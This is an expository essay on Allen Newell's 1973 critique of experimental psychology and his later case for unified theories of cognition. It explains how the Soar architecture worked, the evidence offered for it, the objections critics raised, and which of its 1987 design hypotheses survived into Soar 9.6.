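# Allen Newell's claims for Soar and unified theories of cognition, 1973 to 1990, and how they fared

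## From the 1973 complaint to the call for unified theories

Allen Newell (1927–1992) was an American scientist who worked in both artificial intelligence and psychology. With Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, he wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that in 1956 found proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. According to Simon's *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell used computer simulation from then on to work out how the human mind operates, and spent the last decade of his life on Soar, a program he built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

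In 1973, Newell said he feared that psychologists' excellent experiments might never add up to a theory of the mind. From 1987, he argued that the solution was to develop theories that cover all of human cognition with one set of mechanisms. Both his complaint and his solution rest on ideas from computing.

A cognitive architecture is the set of memories and mechanisms in a mind or program that stay the same whatever task it performs. The term comes from computer hardware, where the same circuits can keep inventories or play games depending on the program in memory. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, applied the idea to people. In their view, the architecture is visible mostly when people fall short of what their goals and knowledge would predict, through slow responses, memory errors and slips of the tongue.

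The control structure is the part of a processing model that determines which basic operation happens next. Newell used the programming language Fortran as an example. Fortran's basic operations include addition, taking a sine and assigning a value to a variable. Its control structure is the set of rules for statement order, repetition and branching that determine when each operation runs. Someone who knows only the operations cannot tell which sequences the machine could run or how long they would take.

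A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the short-term store that holds the current goals, situation and intermediate results. For example, if the goal is to add two digits and both are in working memory, a rule might retrieve their sum. A program made of such rules, called a production system, has no preset order of steps, because any rule that matches can act next. Newell had a practical reason to like this. His General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist, tended to pursue subgoals within subgoals while the top levels of the program had no way to regain control. Simon recalls that production systems began to offer a solution in the mid-1960s.

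### The 1973 argument

Newell made his complaint at a Carnegie symposium, where his job as a discussant was to comment on all the papers. In the printed version, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1973), he described himself as a man in two halves, one delighted with the work and the other distressed. He did not fault the quality of the work, and he counted several of the speakers among his favourite experimenters of all time. But he asked where psychology would be if they all went on producing papers this good until they retired.

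Newell began by describing how psychologists work. When they find a new phenomenon, they run many experiments on what affects it. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena, each with at least one follow-up study that he knew of. They included the moon illusion, the recency effect in recall and the limit on how many chunks short-term memory holds. To make sense of the phenomena, psychologists then ask which side of an opposition the evidence supports. He listed 24 oppositions, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and analog or digital. The procedure resembles twenty questions, the game in which a player identifies an unknown thing by asking yes-or-no questions. It looks like a low-risk policy that yields an answer at every step.

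Newell's next premise was that the questions are never answered. Issues become muddier, people tire of them, and the unresolved ones accumulate. His evidence was an article that had happened to reach him while he was preparing his remarks. It concerned a task in which a listener hears three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three in the right. Reporting the items ear by ear is easier than reporting them pair by pair. Eighteen years earlier, Donald Broadbent had explained this by proposing that switching between ears takes time, and some hundreds of papers had since tried to establish whether he was right. Arthur Wingfield and Dennis Byrnes now proposed that memory decays at a uniform rate, and that the order of report matters because it changes how long each item has to wait. For example, the first item in the right ear is reported fourth when the listener goes ear by ear, but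 second when the listener goes pair by pair. Newell declined to judge their account, but he was confident that it would not settle the question.

One dispute that Newell came across by chance is weak support for "never", and he did not tally how the other oppositions had fared. His own comments even contain a partial counterexample. His list includes the question of whether the mind stores information in a single code or in several, and he told Michael Posner, one of the speakers, that he agreed there were several and that Posner seemed to have ruled out one simple view. But he added that Posner's evidence could not show whether "several codes" meant different contents in one memory or separate memories. This point is more telling than the listening example because it shows that an experimenter can answer the yes-or-no question and still be unable to say what mechanism is at work. That weaker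 premise is easier to defend than the claim that nothing gets settled, and it is enough for the rest of the argument.

Newell traced the trouble to people's ability to do the same task in many ways. He held that to predict what a subject will do, a psychologist must know the subject's goals, the structure of the task and the unchanging structure of the subject's processing mechanisms. The psychologist can then work out the few methods available to the subject, and predict the behaviour from the method. Newell drew two rules from this, which were to know the method the subject is using and never to average over methods. Averaging can create a regularity that no individual shows. If each learner goes from ignorance to knowledge in a single trial, but the trial differs between learners, the group average rises gradually.

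David Klahr's symposium paper provided the best illustration. Klahr measured how long people take to say how many dots they see when there are only a few. At one stage of the analysis, each extra dot added 66 milliseconds. When he removed the trials with eye movements, leaving one subject's single-fixation responses, the increase fell to 25 milliseconds. (Eye movements may not account for the whole drop, since this last sample came from only one person.) The 66-millisecond figure, which had looked like a constant of the mind, mixed trials with and without eye movements. Newell asked whether even 25 milliseconds was the minimum.

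This example supports the premise about methods well. It gives less support to the diagnosis Newell built on it, that disputes stay open because theorists leave out the control structure. Klahr found his mixture through careful data analysis, without a theory of control. Newell would answer that careful analysis has no stopping point, because someone can always think of another method, and that only a theory of the fixed machinery limits the list. His standard example of a theory that left out control was the influential 1968 memory model of Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin. They specified the memories with quantitative precision but said nothing general about control, so they had to concoct a separate model for each task.

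Newell drew a hedged conclusion from this. He imagined psychologists continuing in the same style for thirty years, adding perhaps a hundred phenomena and forty oppositions. He could not convince himself that the results would add up, even with another 300 papers as good as those he had just heard.

### Three remedies and a date

Newell said he did not know exactly what to do, and offered three courses that psychologists could combine.

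One of Newell's proposals was to build complete processing models, meaning programs that carry out the experimental task. The flow diagrams in several symposium papers did not qualify, because nobody could run them to perform the task. William Chase and Simon's work on chess memory came closest because it came with a simulation, but it lacked a psychologically serious account of control. The only such account Newell knew of was the production system. He compared the search for the right one to identifying a computer's machine language from the output of its programs, without seeing any code. Different control schemes imply different times and memory loads, so researchers could in principle distinguish them by using a large and varied set of tasks.

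Another course was to study a single complex task in full. Newell's most instructive example was Donald Dansereau's doctoral thesis on multiplying numbers such as 17 × 638 in the head. Dansereau's model had half a dozen or more parameters, including the times for memory transfers and for single operations. He measured each parameter in small separate experiments, rather than tuning it to fit the multiplication data, and then used the values to predict performance on the full task. All the experiments therefore had to bear on one another. Newell suggested chess as a bigger target and added that the choice of task hardly mattered.

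The last remedy was to build one program for many tasks. Psychologists could keep their assortment of small experiments, as long as a single system performed them all and took in the instructions for each. A program that took a standard intelligence test would also meet the proposal. Soar descends most plainly from this remedy, although it is also a complete processing model.

Newell took the standard of progress behind all three from artificial intelligence, where he said challengers kept producing programs that did everything earlier programs did and more. He saw no such progress in experimental psychology.

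Newell ended the paper by suggesting that perhaps all was well, as his contented half believed, and that by 1992, when he expected to retire, psychologists would have homed in on the essential structure of the mind. This should not be read as a firm prediction, since the rest of the paper doubts such optimism. On 26 May 1992, less than three months before his death that July, he wrote in an invitation to a symposium in his honour that cognitive science had an immense distance to go, and that its researchers did not command their subject as physicists, chemists and biologists command theirs. In the same invitation, reproduced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992), he called his own path since the 1950s immensely cumulative.

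### Simon's reply

In *How to Win at Twenty Questions with Nature*, Simon, Newell's closest collaborator, argued that the game could be won. The paper was the last chapter of *Perception and Production of Fluent Speech*, a collection edited by Cole (1980). As evidence, Simon cited other studies in the volume on how sentence structure shapes the pitch of the voice, how speakers carry out grammatical transformations, and how rapid speech and typing are timed.

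These examples all come from one narrow area, the production of speech and similar rapid movements. They count against the claim that experiments settle nothing, which was already the weak point in Newell's case, but much less against his worry that findings about speech, memory, vision and reasoning will not fit together. Newell and Simon also disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Newell had singled out Simon's chess work as the best model of what he wanted. Newell followed his own advice in Cole's collection, with a chapter linking Harpy, a speech-recognition program, to production systems and human cognition.

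### The case for unified theories

Newell returned to the problem in the William James Lectures at Harvard in the spring of 1987 (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992, *In Pursuit of Mind*). He published the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1990. He used "unified theory of cognition" to mean one set of mechanisms meant to account for the whole range of human perception, thought and action.

Newell wanted a single theory of cognition because a single system produces the behaviour. Gunzelmann, in *Unified Theories of Cognition: Newell's Vision after 25 Years* (2015), quotes a line from Newell's book: "It is one mind that minds them all." Newell allowed that the mind may have modules, even sealed ones, but someone must then explain what each module is for and how they work together, which a theory of one module cannot do. Newell and colleagues had made the same point about experiments. Nearly every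 complete human performance uses perception, memory retrieval, decision and movement together, so a psychologist who studies only part of a performance makes unstated assumptions about the rest. This argument extends the 1973 complaint about missing control structure to everything else a theorist might leave out.

Newell was more optimistic in the book, though, than he had been in 1973, when the abundance of findings worried him and he was unsure of the cure. He wrote of unified theories, "I do not say they are here. But they are within reach", in a passage that Carnegie Mellon University reprinted. His reasons appear in Newell (1992), *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, which argues that psychologists had by then gathered a massive number of reliable regularities and many small theories of particular mechanisms, and had the concepts and tools to start combining them.

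Newell argued entirely by example. He meant Soar to show what a unified theory would look like and that one was feasible, and he applied it to tasks ranging from quick button-press responses and typing to syllogisms and children's judgements about a balance beam. He granted that these treatments varied in depth and adequacy. He also wrote that Soar was not the only candidate and that the field needed several attempts because it was not ready for a single theory. In 1989 he and his co-authors had already discussed Soar alongside Act*, a forerunner of John Anderson's ACT-R, which combines production rules with a separate memory for facts.

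### Cooper and Shallice's objection

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice made the most direct attack on the case for unified theories, as distinct from Soar's details, in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They argued that Newell had not dealt adequately with the difficulties that beset the grand theories of the 1930s, when Clark Hull, Edward Tolman and others each offered general principles of learning meant to cover behaviour in general. A theory that broad has many parts to adjust, so an unwelcome result seldom refutes it. Followers of Hull and Tolman fought for years over latent learning, the question of whether rats learn a maze without reward. Latent learning is on Newell's 1973 list of oppositions, which is awkward for him because rival grand theories had produced one of the disputes he hoped broader theories would end.

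A running program gives some protection that Hull lacked, since it either does the task or fails. But it brings the other difficulty that Cooper and Shallice raised, irrelevant specification. Programmers must fix every detail before a program will run, including many on which psychologists have no evidence. When the output matches human data, or misses, it is hard to tell whether the theory or these added details are responsible. Newell had faulted flow diagrams for specifying too little, and his remedy leads to specifying too much. Programmers can reduce the problem by stating which details belong to the theory. Cooper and Shallice thought Soar did not do this adequately. They called it ill specified as a computational and psychological theory, judged its methodological foundations insecure, and concluded that it did not stand up to close empirical scrutiny.

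They still called unified theories potentially important and Soar an impressive body of research, and they did not think the difficulties ruled such theories out. But they demanded rigorous empirical testing and extreme care about method. Their criticism leaves Newell's goal viable but removes any presumption that breadth by itself counts in a theory's favour.

### What would count as evidence

Newell's statements are of different kinds, and a finding that damages one may leave another untouched.

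Some of Newell's claims are forecasts. In 1973 he warned that if psychologists carried on in the same style for thirty years, their results might well not add up. That forecast would be supported if the oppositions he listed were still open in the early 2000s, and undermined if ordinary experiments had closed a good number of them and later work had built on the values measured in earlier work. If psychologists had changed their style in the meantime, the forecast would be untested. In the *Précis* he also expected the need for integration to keep growing. His claim that unified theories were "within reach" is a forecast too, but it has no deadline. A theory that handled perception, memory, language and action with the same mechanisms and settings would bear it out. No single failure can refute it, though it becomes less plausible with every decade of patchy coverage.

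Newell's three remedies and his call for several competing unified theories are proposals to the field. The best test of a proposal is whether researchers who followed it got the accumulation he promised. Uptake mainly measures his influence, since advice can be sound even if nobody takes it. Dario Salvucci, a speaker at the 2015 symposium that Gunzelmann introduced, gave a rough assessment of uptake. He judged that architecture researchers had largely pursued complete models and complex tasks, and had given much less attention to one program for many tasks.

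Design hypotheses are the claims about the mind that Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom built into Soar, such as the claim that all long-term knowledge takes the form of production rules. They can be tested against human timing, errors and learning across many tasks, and by checking whether a program limited to the proposed mechanism can do those tasks at all. If Soar's developers later added a different mechanism, that would be evidence against the original claim of sufficiency, but weaker evidence about people, since developers may add mechanisms for engineering reasons. Newell and colleagues admitted that the programs an architecture executes obscure its effects on behaviour, and that comparing two architectures is extremely difficult. A failed design hypothesis does not refute the call for unified theories, because Newell offered Soar as one example among several to come. But he rested his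 whole case for feasibility on Soar, so if it had failed completely, he would have had very little evidence that anyone could build a unified theory.

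## How Soar worked and what evidence Newell offered for it

Soar had been running since 1982, and its developers later changed several of its parts. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, described the version in use around the time of Newell's Harvard lectures. Their main example was the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty cell until the tiles reach a set arrangement. Here is one starting position with its goal:

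```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

### One move in the eight puzzle

A problem space is a set of states, with operators that turn one state into another, in which a problem solver looks for a goal state. In the eight puzzle, the states are arrangements of the tiles and the operators slide a tile. From the start above, Soar could slide the 6 down, the 5 left or the 7 right. Soar represented every task as a problem space, including routine ones. If its rules settled each choice immediately, Soar carried out a procedure without searching.

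Soar kept all its long-term knowledge as production rules. Seven rules were enough to set up the eight puzzle, propose the legal slides, carry out the chosen slide and recognise the goal. Soar also came with 52 general rules, including some for comparing options when it had no better guidance.

Soar worked in decision cycles. At the start of a cycle, every rule whose conditions matched working memory added information at the same time. The additions could make further rules match, so Soar repeated the process until no rule had anything to add. Rules could only add information, not choose a move. Some of this information took the form of preferences, which are statements that an option is acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or that it is better than, worse than or as good as another. A fixed decision procedure then used the preferences to pick an option. This procedure contained no knowledge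 about the puzzle, so a programmer could improve Soar's play by adding a rule without changing anything else. For instance, one optional rule marked a slide as best if it moved a tile into its goal cell.

Without that rule, Soar had no basis for choosing among the three slides. It had reached an impasse, meaning that its available knowledge did not settle what to do next. An impasse could occur when options tied, as here, when preferences contradicted each other, when rules rejected every option, or when no rule could carry out the operator Soar had picked. In each case Soar set up a subgoal to find the missing knowledge and worked on it with problem spaces, rules and preferences, as it did on the original task. A subgoal could reach its own impasse, so subgoals could nest to any depth.

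Soar avoided the General Problem Solver's trouble with nested subgoals because its decision procedure checked the goals from the top down on every cycle. As soon as Soar could settle a higher choice, it dropped all the subgoals beneath that choice.

In the example, Soar broke the tie by trying out each slide internally. Sliding the 6 down put it in its goal cell, which scored 1. Sliding the 5 or the 7 took a tile out of its goal cell, which scored −1. Rules turned the scores into preferences, and the decision procedure picked the 6. This is steepest-ascent hill climbing, a standard search method that always takes the step with the best score. No rule in Soar spelled it out. Laird and colleagues reproduced about thirty standard methods in various versions of Soar, often by adding only a few rules.

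When a subgoal ended, chunking stored the result as a new production rule. Soar traced back through the rules that had led to the result to find which facts from before the impasse they had used. These facts became the new rule's conditions. Soar then replaced the labels of particular objects with variables. In this way, chunking could generalise to some extent, although it only stored results. In the example, the new rule gave a score of 1 to any slide that would move a tile into its goal cell. It applied to every tile because nothing in the subgoal had depended on the tile being the 6.

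### How much the learning helped

On another eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 states without chunking, 15 with it, and 10 when it ran the same problem again after learning. In a separate test, Soar first learned on a puzzle with a different start, goal and intermediate positions. It then examined 16 states on the original problem, with no further learning.

The figures of 15 and 16 matter most, because they show that rules helped in positions other than those where Soar had learned them. The figure of 10 mainly shows that Soar could reuse stored answers instead of working them out again. These are single runs on a toy problem, though, and chunking made Soar faster without improving its choice of moves. If the scoring method led Soar to prefer a poor move, the new rules did too.

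How much Soar generalised also depended on how a programmer described the board. Laird and colleagues showed this with a technique of Richard Korf's, which solves the puzzle from any starting position using a table of 35 move sequences. Soar would have needed 170 rules to store the table if the sequences had no rules in common. It needed 112 when the board was described as a simple grid of numbers, and 61 when the description directly recorded which cells were neighbours and where each tile belonged. People chose the better description, and Laird and colleagues listed the creation of new representations among the abilities Soar still lacked.

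### R1-Soar

A harder test involved R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX and PDP-11 computers. R1 had about 3,300 rules and a database of more than 7,000 components. Its programmers had built in knowledge of what to do at nearly every step. R1-Soar did part of the same job but began with only a basic description of the task, so it had to search. The researchers ran R1-Soar on one small order with different amounts of hand-written guidance and counted the decision cycles it took.

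| Hand-written guidance rules | Learning off | Learning on | Rerun after learning | New rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

Soar's general mechanisms worked on a real industrial task, and one program could move from slow search to quick, knowledgeable performance. Learning shortened the first run by 72% even with no guidance, but ten well-chosen rules without learning shortened it more, to 150 cycles. The seven-cycle reruns are the most dramatic result but the least informative, because Soar was repeating an order it had already solved.

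The version in this test covered only about 16% of R1's functions. A later one covered about 25%, including the most complex part of the job, and Laird and colleagues considered this enough to show that full coverage would be straightforward. By then Digital was revising R1 with ideas from R1-Soar's problem structure. This is some evidence that the approach was useful, but it does not show that Soar could have replaced the whole system.

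Laird and colleagues tested the larger version on 15 typical orders. On the first pass with learning, the number of cycles fell by an average of 14%, mostly because Soar reused what it had learned earlier in the same order. Transfer between orders was small, and some of it was harmful because overly general rules sent Soar down wrong paths. The total saving reached 84% after a second learning pass, but that pass reran the same 15 orders.

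They partly blamed the hand-written rules, many of which checked for specific numbers where they could have compared two values. Chunking would then have passed this narrowness on to the rules it built. The explanation is plausible, but they did not rewrite the rules and repeat the test. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of learning in Soar*, reported a somewhat better result from a program that designed sorting algorithms. Learning on one algorithm reduced the work on another by up to 20%. They had adopted the hypothesis that chunking was sufficient for all learning, but said they had not tried to test it definitively.

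### A time scale for the mind

None of this shows that people think as Soar does, and the 1987 paper set that question aside. Newell took it up in his 1990 book, starting with time. He and his colleagues had already listed operating in real time as one of ten requirements for a human cognitive architecture. In the book, he made this requirement quantitative by matching parts of Soar to levels of activity in the brain and mind.

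| Approximate time | Level of human activity | Counterpart in Soar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | Neural circuit | Matching a rule |
| 100 milliseconds | Simple deliberate act | One decision cycle |
| 1 second | Simple operation | Carrying out a simple operator |
| 10 seconds | Small task | A sequence of operators in a problem space |

Newell argued that if a neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds and people can do something simple and purposeful within a second, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. An architecture that needed thousands of consecutive steps for an ordinary response could not be the human one. This limit rules out many programs and favours designs like Soar's that retrieve a lot of knowledge in parallel before each choice.

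The running program roughly fitted the scheme. Soar's rules usually finished adding information in fewer than ten rounds per decision, or less than 100 milliseconds at 10 milliseconds a round. But these times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and 100 milliseconds could easily mean 30 or 300. Matching one response time is therefore weak evidence, and a better test is whether Soar predicts how response times change with practice or difficulty.

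### The practice curve, worked through

Robert Seibel's experiment from 1963 provides such a test. A person rests their fingers on ten buttons and faces ten lights. Some of the lights come on, and the person presses the matching buttons as quickly as possible. Response times in this task follow a power law,

T = B × N^(−α),

where T is the time, N is the number of practice trials, and B and α are constants. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same percentage. If α is 0.3, for example, the cut is about 19%.

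A simplified calculation shows why chunking produces a curve of roughly this shape. Suppose Soar needs one decision cycle, or 100 milliseconds, for each group of lights it can handle as a unit. It starts by handling ten lights separately, which takes one second. Two lights have four on-off patterns, and with random displays Soar needs about 8 trials on average to see all four. Once it has rules for pairs, the time falls to half a second. Five lights have 32 patterns, which take about 130 trials to see, and rules for groups of five reduce the time to 0.2 seconds. The full display has 1,023 patterns, because at least one light is always on. Seeing them all takes about 7,700 trials and saves only another tenth of a second. The early gains are large and come fast because small patterns recur often.

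Steier and colleagues reported that Soar reproduced the power law on Seibel's task when they treated the number of decision cycles as the response time. This is a point in favour of a unified theory, because a mechanism built for problem solving also produced a human practice curve. But it was hardly a new prediction, since Rosenbloom and Newell had already used chunking to simulate practice on this task before adding it to Soar.

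The result also depended on a setting that controlled when Soar learned from a subgoal. For the practice curve, Soar learned from the bottom up, storing a result only when the subgoal had no unlearned subgoals beneath it. For the eight puzzle and the first R1-Soar test, it stored the result of every subgoal at once. A theory of human learning should specify which setting applies to people. This gap lends support to the complaint in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* that Soar was ill specified as a psychological theory.

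### The rest of the human data

The treatment of quick responses was among the most quantitative parts of the book, because Newell could count the mental steps and compare the total with measured times. Besides simple and two-choice reactions, he covered typing and stimulus-response compatibility, the finding that people respond faster when the arrangement of the buttons naturally matches that of the signals. He also covered the Sternberg task, in which people decide whether an item was on a list they have just memorised. Their response time rises linearly with the length of the list.

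His account of memory was less developed. Chunking clearly made Soar faster, but critics doubted that it could store new facts. Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell had responded by having Soar learn to recognise and recall new objects. Doing these two simple tasks falls well short of a theory of human memory.

As evidence on reasoning, Newell used cryptarithmetic, in which people work out which digit each letter stands for in a sum such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. He compared Soar's search with the record of a person thinking aloud. Such a record shows the order of one person's steps in detail but provides little evidence about people in general.

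Syllogisms were a better test of whether Soar made the same mistakes as people. A typical problem asks what follows from "some B are A" and "no C are B", and the answer is that some A are not C. Soar borrowed its approach from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who held that people imagine situations that fit the premises and find a problem harder the more situations they must consider. The model's success is therefore partly due to his theory. Newell added to it by making it run on the same mechanisms as everything else Soar did.

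In sentence verification, people judge whether a sentence such as "the star is above the plus" fits a picture. Newell combined this task with a model of how people take instructions, which met his own 1973 request for a program that could be told what task to do. The language was very simple.

In the balance-beam task, children predict which side of a beam will go down when weights hang at different distances from the centre. Robert Siegler had found that children pass through four stages, from looking only at the weights to calculating the turning forces correctly. Soar modelled this progress by building new problem spaces after its predictions failed. This work and most of Newell's discussion of language were early explorations, which he put in his last chapter, "Along the Frontiers".

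### Objections and replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a set of commentaries on the book in 1992, with a reply by Newell. Eight more reviews appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1993, after his death, and Rosenbloom and Laird answered them in *On Unified Theories of Cognition* (1993).

In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, one of the 1992 commentaries, the philosopher Patrick Suppes objected that problem spaces are too general to explain much. He compared the idea to announcing that all of physics concerns particles, which would achieve little until someone added specific assumptions and applied them in detail. He suggested instead that the mind consists of many distinct modules, only a few of which are problem spaces. Marvin Minsky, one of the 1993 reviewers, was also known for the view that a mind is made of many different simple agents.

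The physics comparison is a strong argument against treating problem spaces as a discovery in themselves. It is a weaker argument against Soar as a whole, because impasses and chunking add specific assumptions that data can contradict. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, acknowledged that language and problem solving might be separate modules, each with its own architecture. They preferred to look for the smallest set of components common, as far as possible, to all cognition. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it isn't evidence that the mind is built that way.

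Suppes's central criticism was the lack of language. He estimated that more than 10,000 articles had reported substantial data on how people acquire language, and Newell had dealt with none of them. In *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (1993), Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird accepted the commentators' points as challenges and listed the work begun since the book, including programs that understood sentences and learned from written instructions. Richard Lewis was using Soar to explain why people stumble over grammatical sentences such as "Without her contributions failed to come in". This work made progress on comprehension but did not address Suppes's example of how children learn to speak.

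Suppes also thought that Soar gave probability too small a role, although people face uncertainty whenever they perceive, plan or act. He noted that probability is central to connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, and he wanted Newell to compare the two approaches more fully. Rosenbloom and colleagues could point to an attempt to run Soar on a neural network. Their list included uncertainty as a challenge but gave no work that addressed it, so they left this objection unanswered.

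Short-term memory was another challenge on the list, because people can hold only a few items in mind and Soar's working memory had no built-in limit. Newell replied in 1992 that theorists who proposed such limits had not shown that a person could function intelligently with them. This was a fair demand, since a memory too small for following a conversation cannot be the human one. But a complete theory must also explain why people forget, which was the problem for Soar.

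The most far-reaching challenge was what Rosenbloom and colleagues called the undetermined character of psychological theory in Soar. Lehman and colleagues later summarized their approach as "behavior = architecture × content", where content means the knowledge and goals that a modeller supplies. Soar can run many different sets of rules for the same task. This is the problem of irrelevant specification again, because the modeller's choices add details that the theory doesn't determine. In reply, Rosenbloom and colleagues cited only Scott Huffman's new work on deriving the limits that a unified theory places on models of particular tasks. The objection is strongest for cryptarithmetic and syllogisms, where modellers supplied the problem spaces, and weaker for the practice curve, whose shape comes largely from chunking.

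## What became of Soar's design hypotheses

Laird and colleagues ended their 1987 paper with eleven hypotheses about the structure a general intelligence needs. They considered two of these, on symbols and goals, almost universal in artificial intelligence at the time. Only Soar embodied the claim that general search methods emerge from knowledge of the task. Most of the others were familiar ideas that few researchers had taken as far as Soar did.

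Thirty-five years later, Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, described version 9.6. Set against that version, the hypotheses have fared as follows. ("Weak methods" are general search methods, such as hill climbing, that need little knowledge of the task.)

| Hypothesis | What it said in 1987 | Soar 9.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical symbol system | A general intelligence must be a symbolic system | Mostly symbols, plus numerical weights and a non-symbolic system for space and vision | Changed |
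| Goal structure | A symbolic goal system maintains control | A stack of symbolic states organises control | Kept |
| Uniform elementary representation | Declarative knowledge has one elementary representation | Facts and episodes share one symbolic format, but images and 3D scenes have their own | Changed |
| Problem space | Problem spaces organise all goal-directed behaviour | States and operators remain, but Soar no longer selects a problem space as a separate step | Changed |
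| Production system | Production rules are the right form for all long-term knowledge | Rules hold skills, while facts and episodes have separate memories | Dropped |
| Universal subgoaling | Any decision can become the object of a subgoal | Trouble in proposing, choosing or applying an operator leads to a "substate", the newer name for a subgoal | Kept |
| Automatic subgoaling | All goals arise from impasses | All substates arise from impasses, but working memory can also hold goals in any form | Mostly kept |
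| Control knowledge | Any amount of knowledge can bear on a decision | Rules still supply preferences, some of them now numerical | Kept |
| Weak methods | Weak methods are the basic methods of intelligence | Soar still plans with them, but also uses recalled episodes, mental imagery and learned values | Changed |
| Weak-method emergence | Weak methods arise directly from knowledge of the task | Different search methods still arise from different knowledge | Kept |
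| Uniform learning | Chunking is the general learning mechanism | Chunking is one of several mechanisms | Dropped |

Soar's way of making decisions has largely survived. The largest changes affected its uniformity, meaning the claims that declarative knowledge has one elementary representation, that rules hold all long-term knowledge and that all learning happens through chunking. Uniformity mattered to the case for Soar as a unified theory because a theory with one memory and one learning mechanism has few parts that researchers can adjust after an unwelcome result.

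Laird and colleagues knew in 1987 that the claim about rules had not been properly tested. Other programs that kept everything in rules did not learn, so they could not show whether rules would work as a memory for facts. Soar did learn, but it could not yet learn facts from the outside world.

### Why learning facts by chunking was hard

Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, concluded that Soar dealt well with knowledge of how to do things, but that its handling of facts and events raised serious questions. They used a memory experiment to explain the problem. A person is given a list that includes the nonsense word "gaf", and may later have to say whether "gaf" was on the list (recognition) or name the words on the list (recall).

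Recognition was fairly easy. Soar examined "gaf" in a subgoal and returned the result that it had seen the word. Chunking stored a rule that would mark "gaf" as familiar the next time it appeared.

For recall, Soar needed a rule that would produce "gaf" when "gaf" was absent. The obvious method was to copy the word in a subgoal and return the copy as the result. But Soar had to examine the word to copy it, and chunking turns whatever a result depended on into a condition of the new rule. Soar therefore learned the wrong rule:

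```
Wanted:   IF   the context is list 1
          THEN produce "gaf"

Learned:  IF   the context is list 1
          AND  "gaf" is already in working memory
          THEN produce "gaf"
```

The learned rule is useless for recall because it needs the answer as its cue. Rosenbloom and colleagues called this the data chunking problem.

They worked around this by giving Soar the 26 letters in advance and having it build the word from them. Soar still needed the "gaf" it had seen to choose the letters and to decide when to stop, but "gaf" had to stay out of the new rule's conditions. When choosing letters, Soar used "gaf" only to set preferences. Chunking ignored preferences of this kind because they affect how quickly Soar finds a result, not whether the result is correct. To decide when to stop, Soar used the recognition rule, stopping when it had built a word that it recognised but could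 not yet recall. Comparing the word with "gaf" directly would have put "gaf" back into the conditions.

This worked, but Soar could stop at a different familiar word and have to try again. The programs also ignored context, so they did not learn which list a word came from.

Facts posed another difficulty because a fact such as "Fido is a dog" is always true, so a rule for recalling it should not depend on a particular context. But a rule with no conditions would act all the time, and many such rules would flood working memory with irrelevant facts. Soar dealt with this by learning a branching series of tests on the letters of names. For example, if it had already learned about Fred and then encountered Fido, it retrieved Fred, found that Fido's third letter was "d" instead of "e", and learned a rule for switching from Fred to Fido.

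The data chunking problem returned when Soar had to learn pairs, such as answering "bej" when shown "gaf". Its rule for the pair needed the "b" of "bej" as a cue, so Soar had to store a partial description of the answer, recall that description when it saw "gaf", and then use it to look up "bej".

Rosenbloom and colleagues admitted that Soar had to go through "contortions" to learn facts, and that they would probably not have designed its memory for events this way from scratch. They still argued against rushing to add separate memories, because a new mechanism can disrupt the existing ones and the number of possible interactions grows rapidly. Adding one early also keeps researchers from discovering what the existing mechanisms can do.

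Rosenbloom and colleagues found that Soar could not store a raw copy of what it perceived, and had to reconstruct it from things it already knew. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had argued in 1932 that human memory is also reconstructive. The resemblance is interesting because nobody had designed Soar to have this property. But it is weak evidence about people unless Soar's memory is shown to fail in the ways theirs does. Rosenbloom and colleagues left the comparison with human abilities and limits to future work. They also left open where a learner would get its starting parts if no programmer supplied an alphabet.

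### The redesign

Soar relied on a single long-term memory of rules until the early 2000s. Laird, in *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2008), explained why he and his students had added others. Data chunking was possible but not easy, because an agent had to know in advance what kinds of structure it might need to store and had to interrupt its task to force an impasse. The resulting rules required an exact match with the cue. Laird doubted that a generally intelligent agent would naturally learn this way.

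Semantic memory, the new store for facts, removes these obstacles. An agent puts a partial description, such as "a room with a trash can", into working memory, and Soar retrieves the fact that fits best. Soar chooses between candidates partly by numerical weights called activations, an idea its developers took from ACT-R. Facts gain activation from recent and frequent use and from links to whatever is in working memory. If an agent is reasoning about a river, the word "bank" is more likely to retrieve the side of a river than a financial institution. But version 9.6 still cannot learn facts automatically, so an agent must decide to store each one.

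Episodic memory does work automatically. After every decision, Soar stores a snapshot of the current situation, and an agent can later retrieve a matching episode and replay what happened next. Laird thought episodic memory would be even harder to achieve with chunking than semantic memory would.

Soar also gained reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to reward. Some rules now attach a number to an operator to estimate the future reward from choosing it. After the operator has acted, Soar corrects the estimate. In a standard form of the method, the correction is

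new = old + α × (reward + γ × next − old),

where "next" is the estimate for the following operator, α sets the speed of learning and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the old estimate is 2, there is no immediate reward, the next estimate is 5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 2.25. Chunking could hardly do this job, because it learns only from impasses and only adds rules, whereas reinforcement learning changes the numbers in existing rules after any decision.

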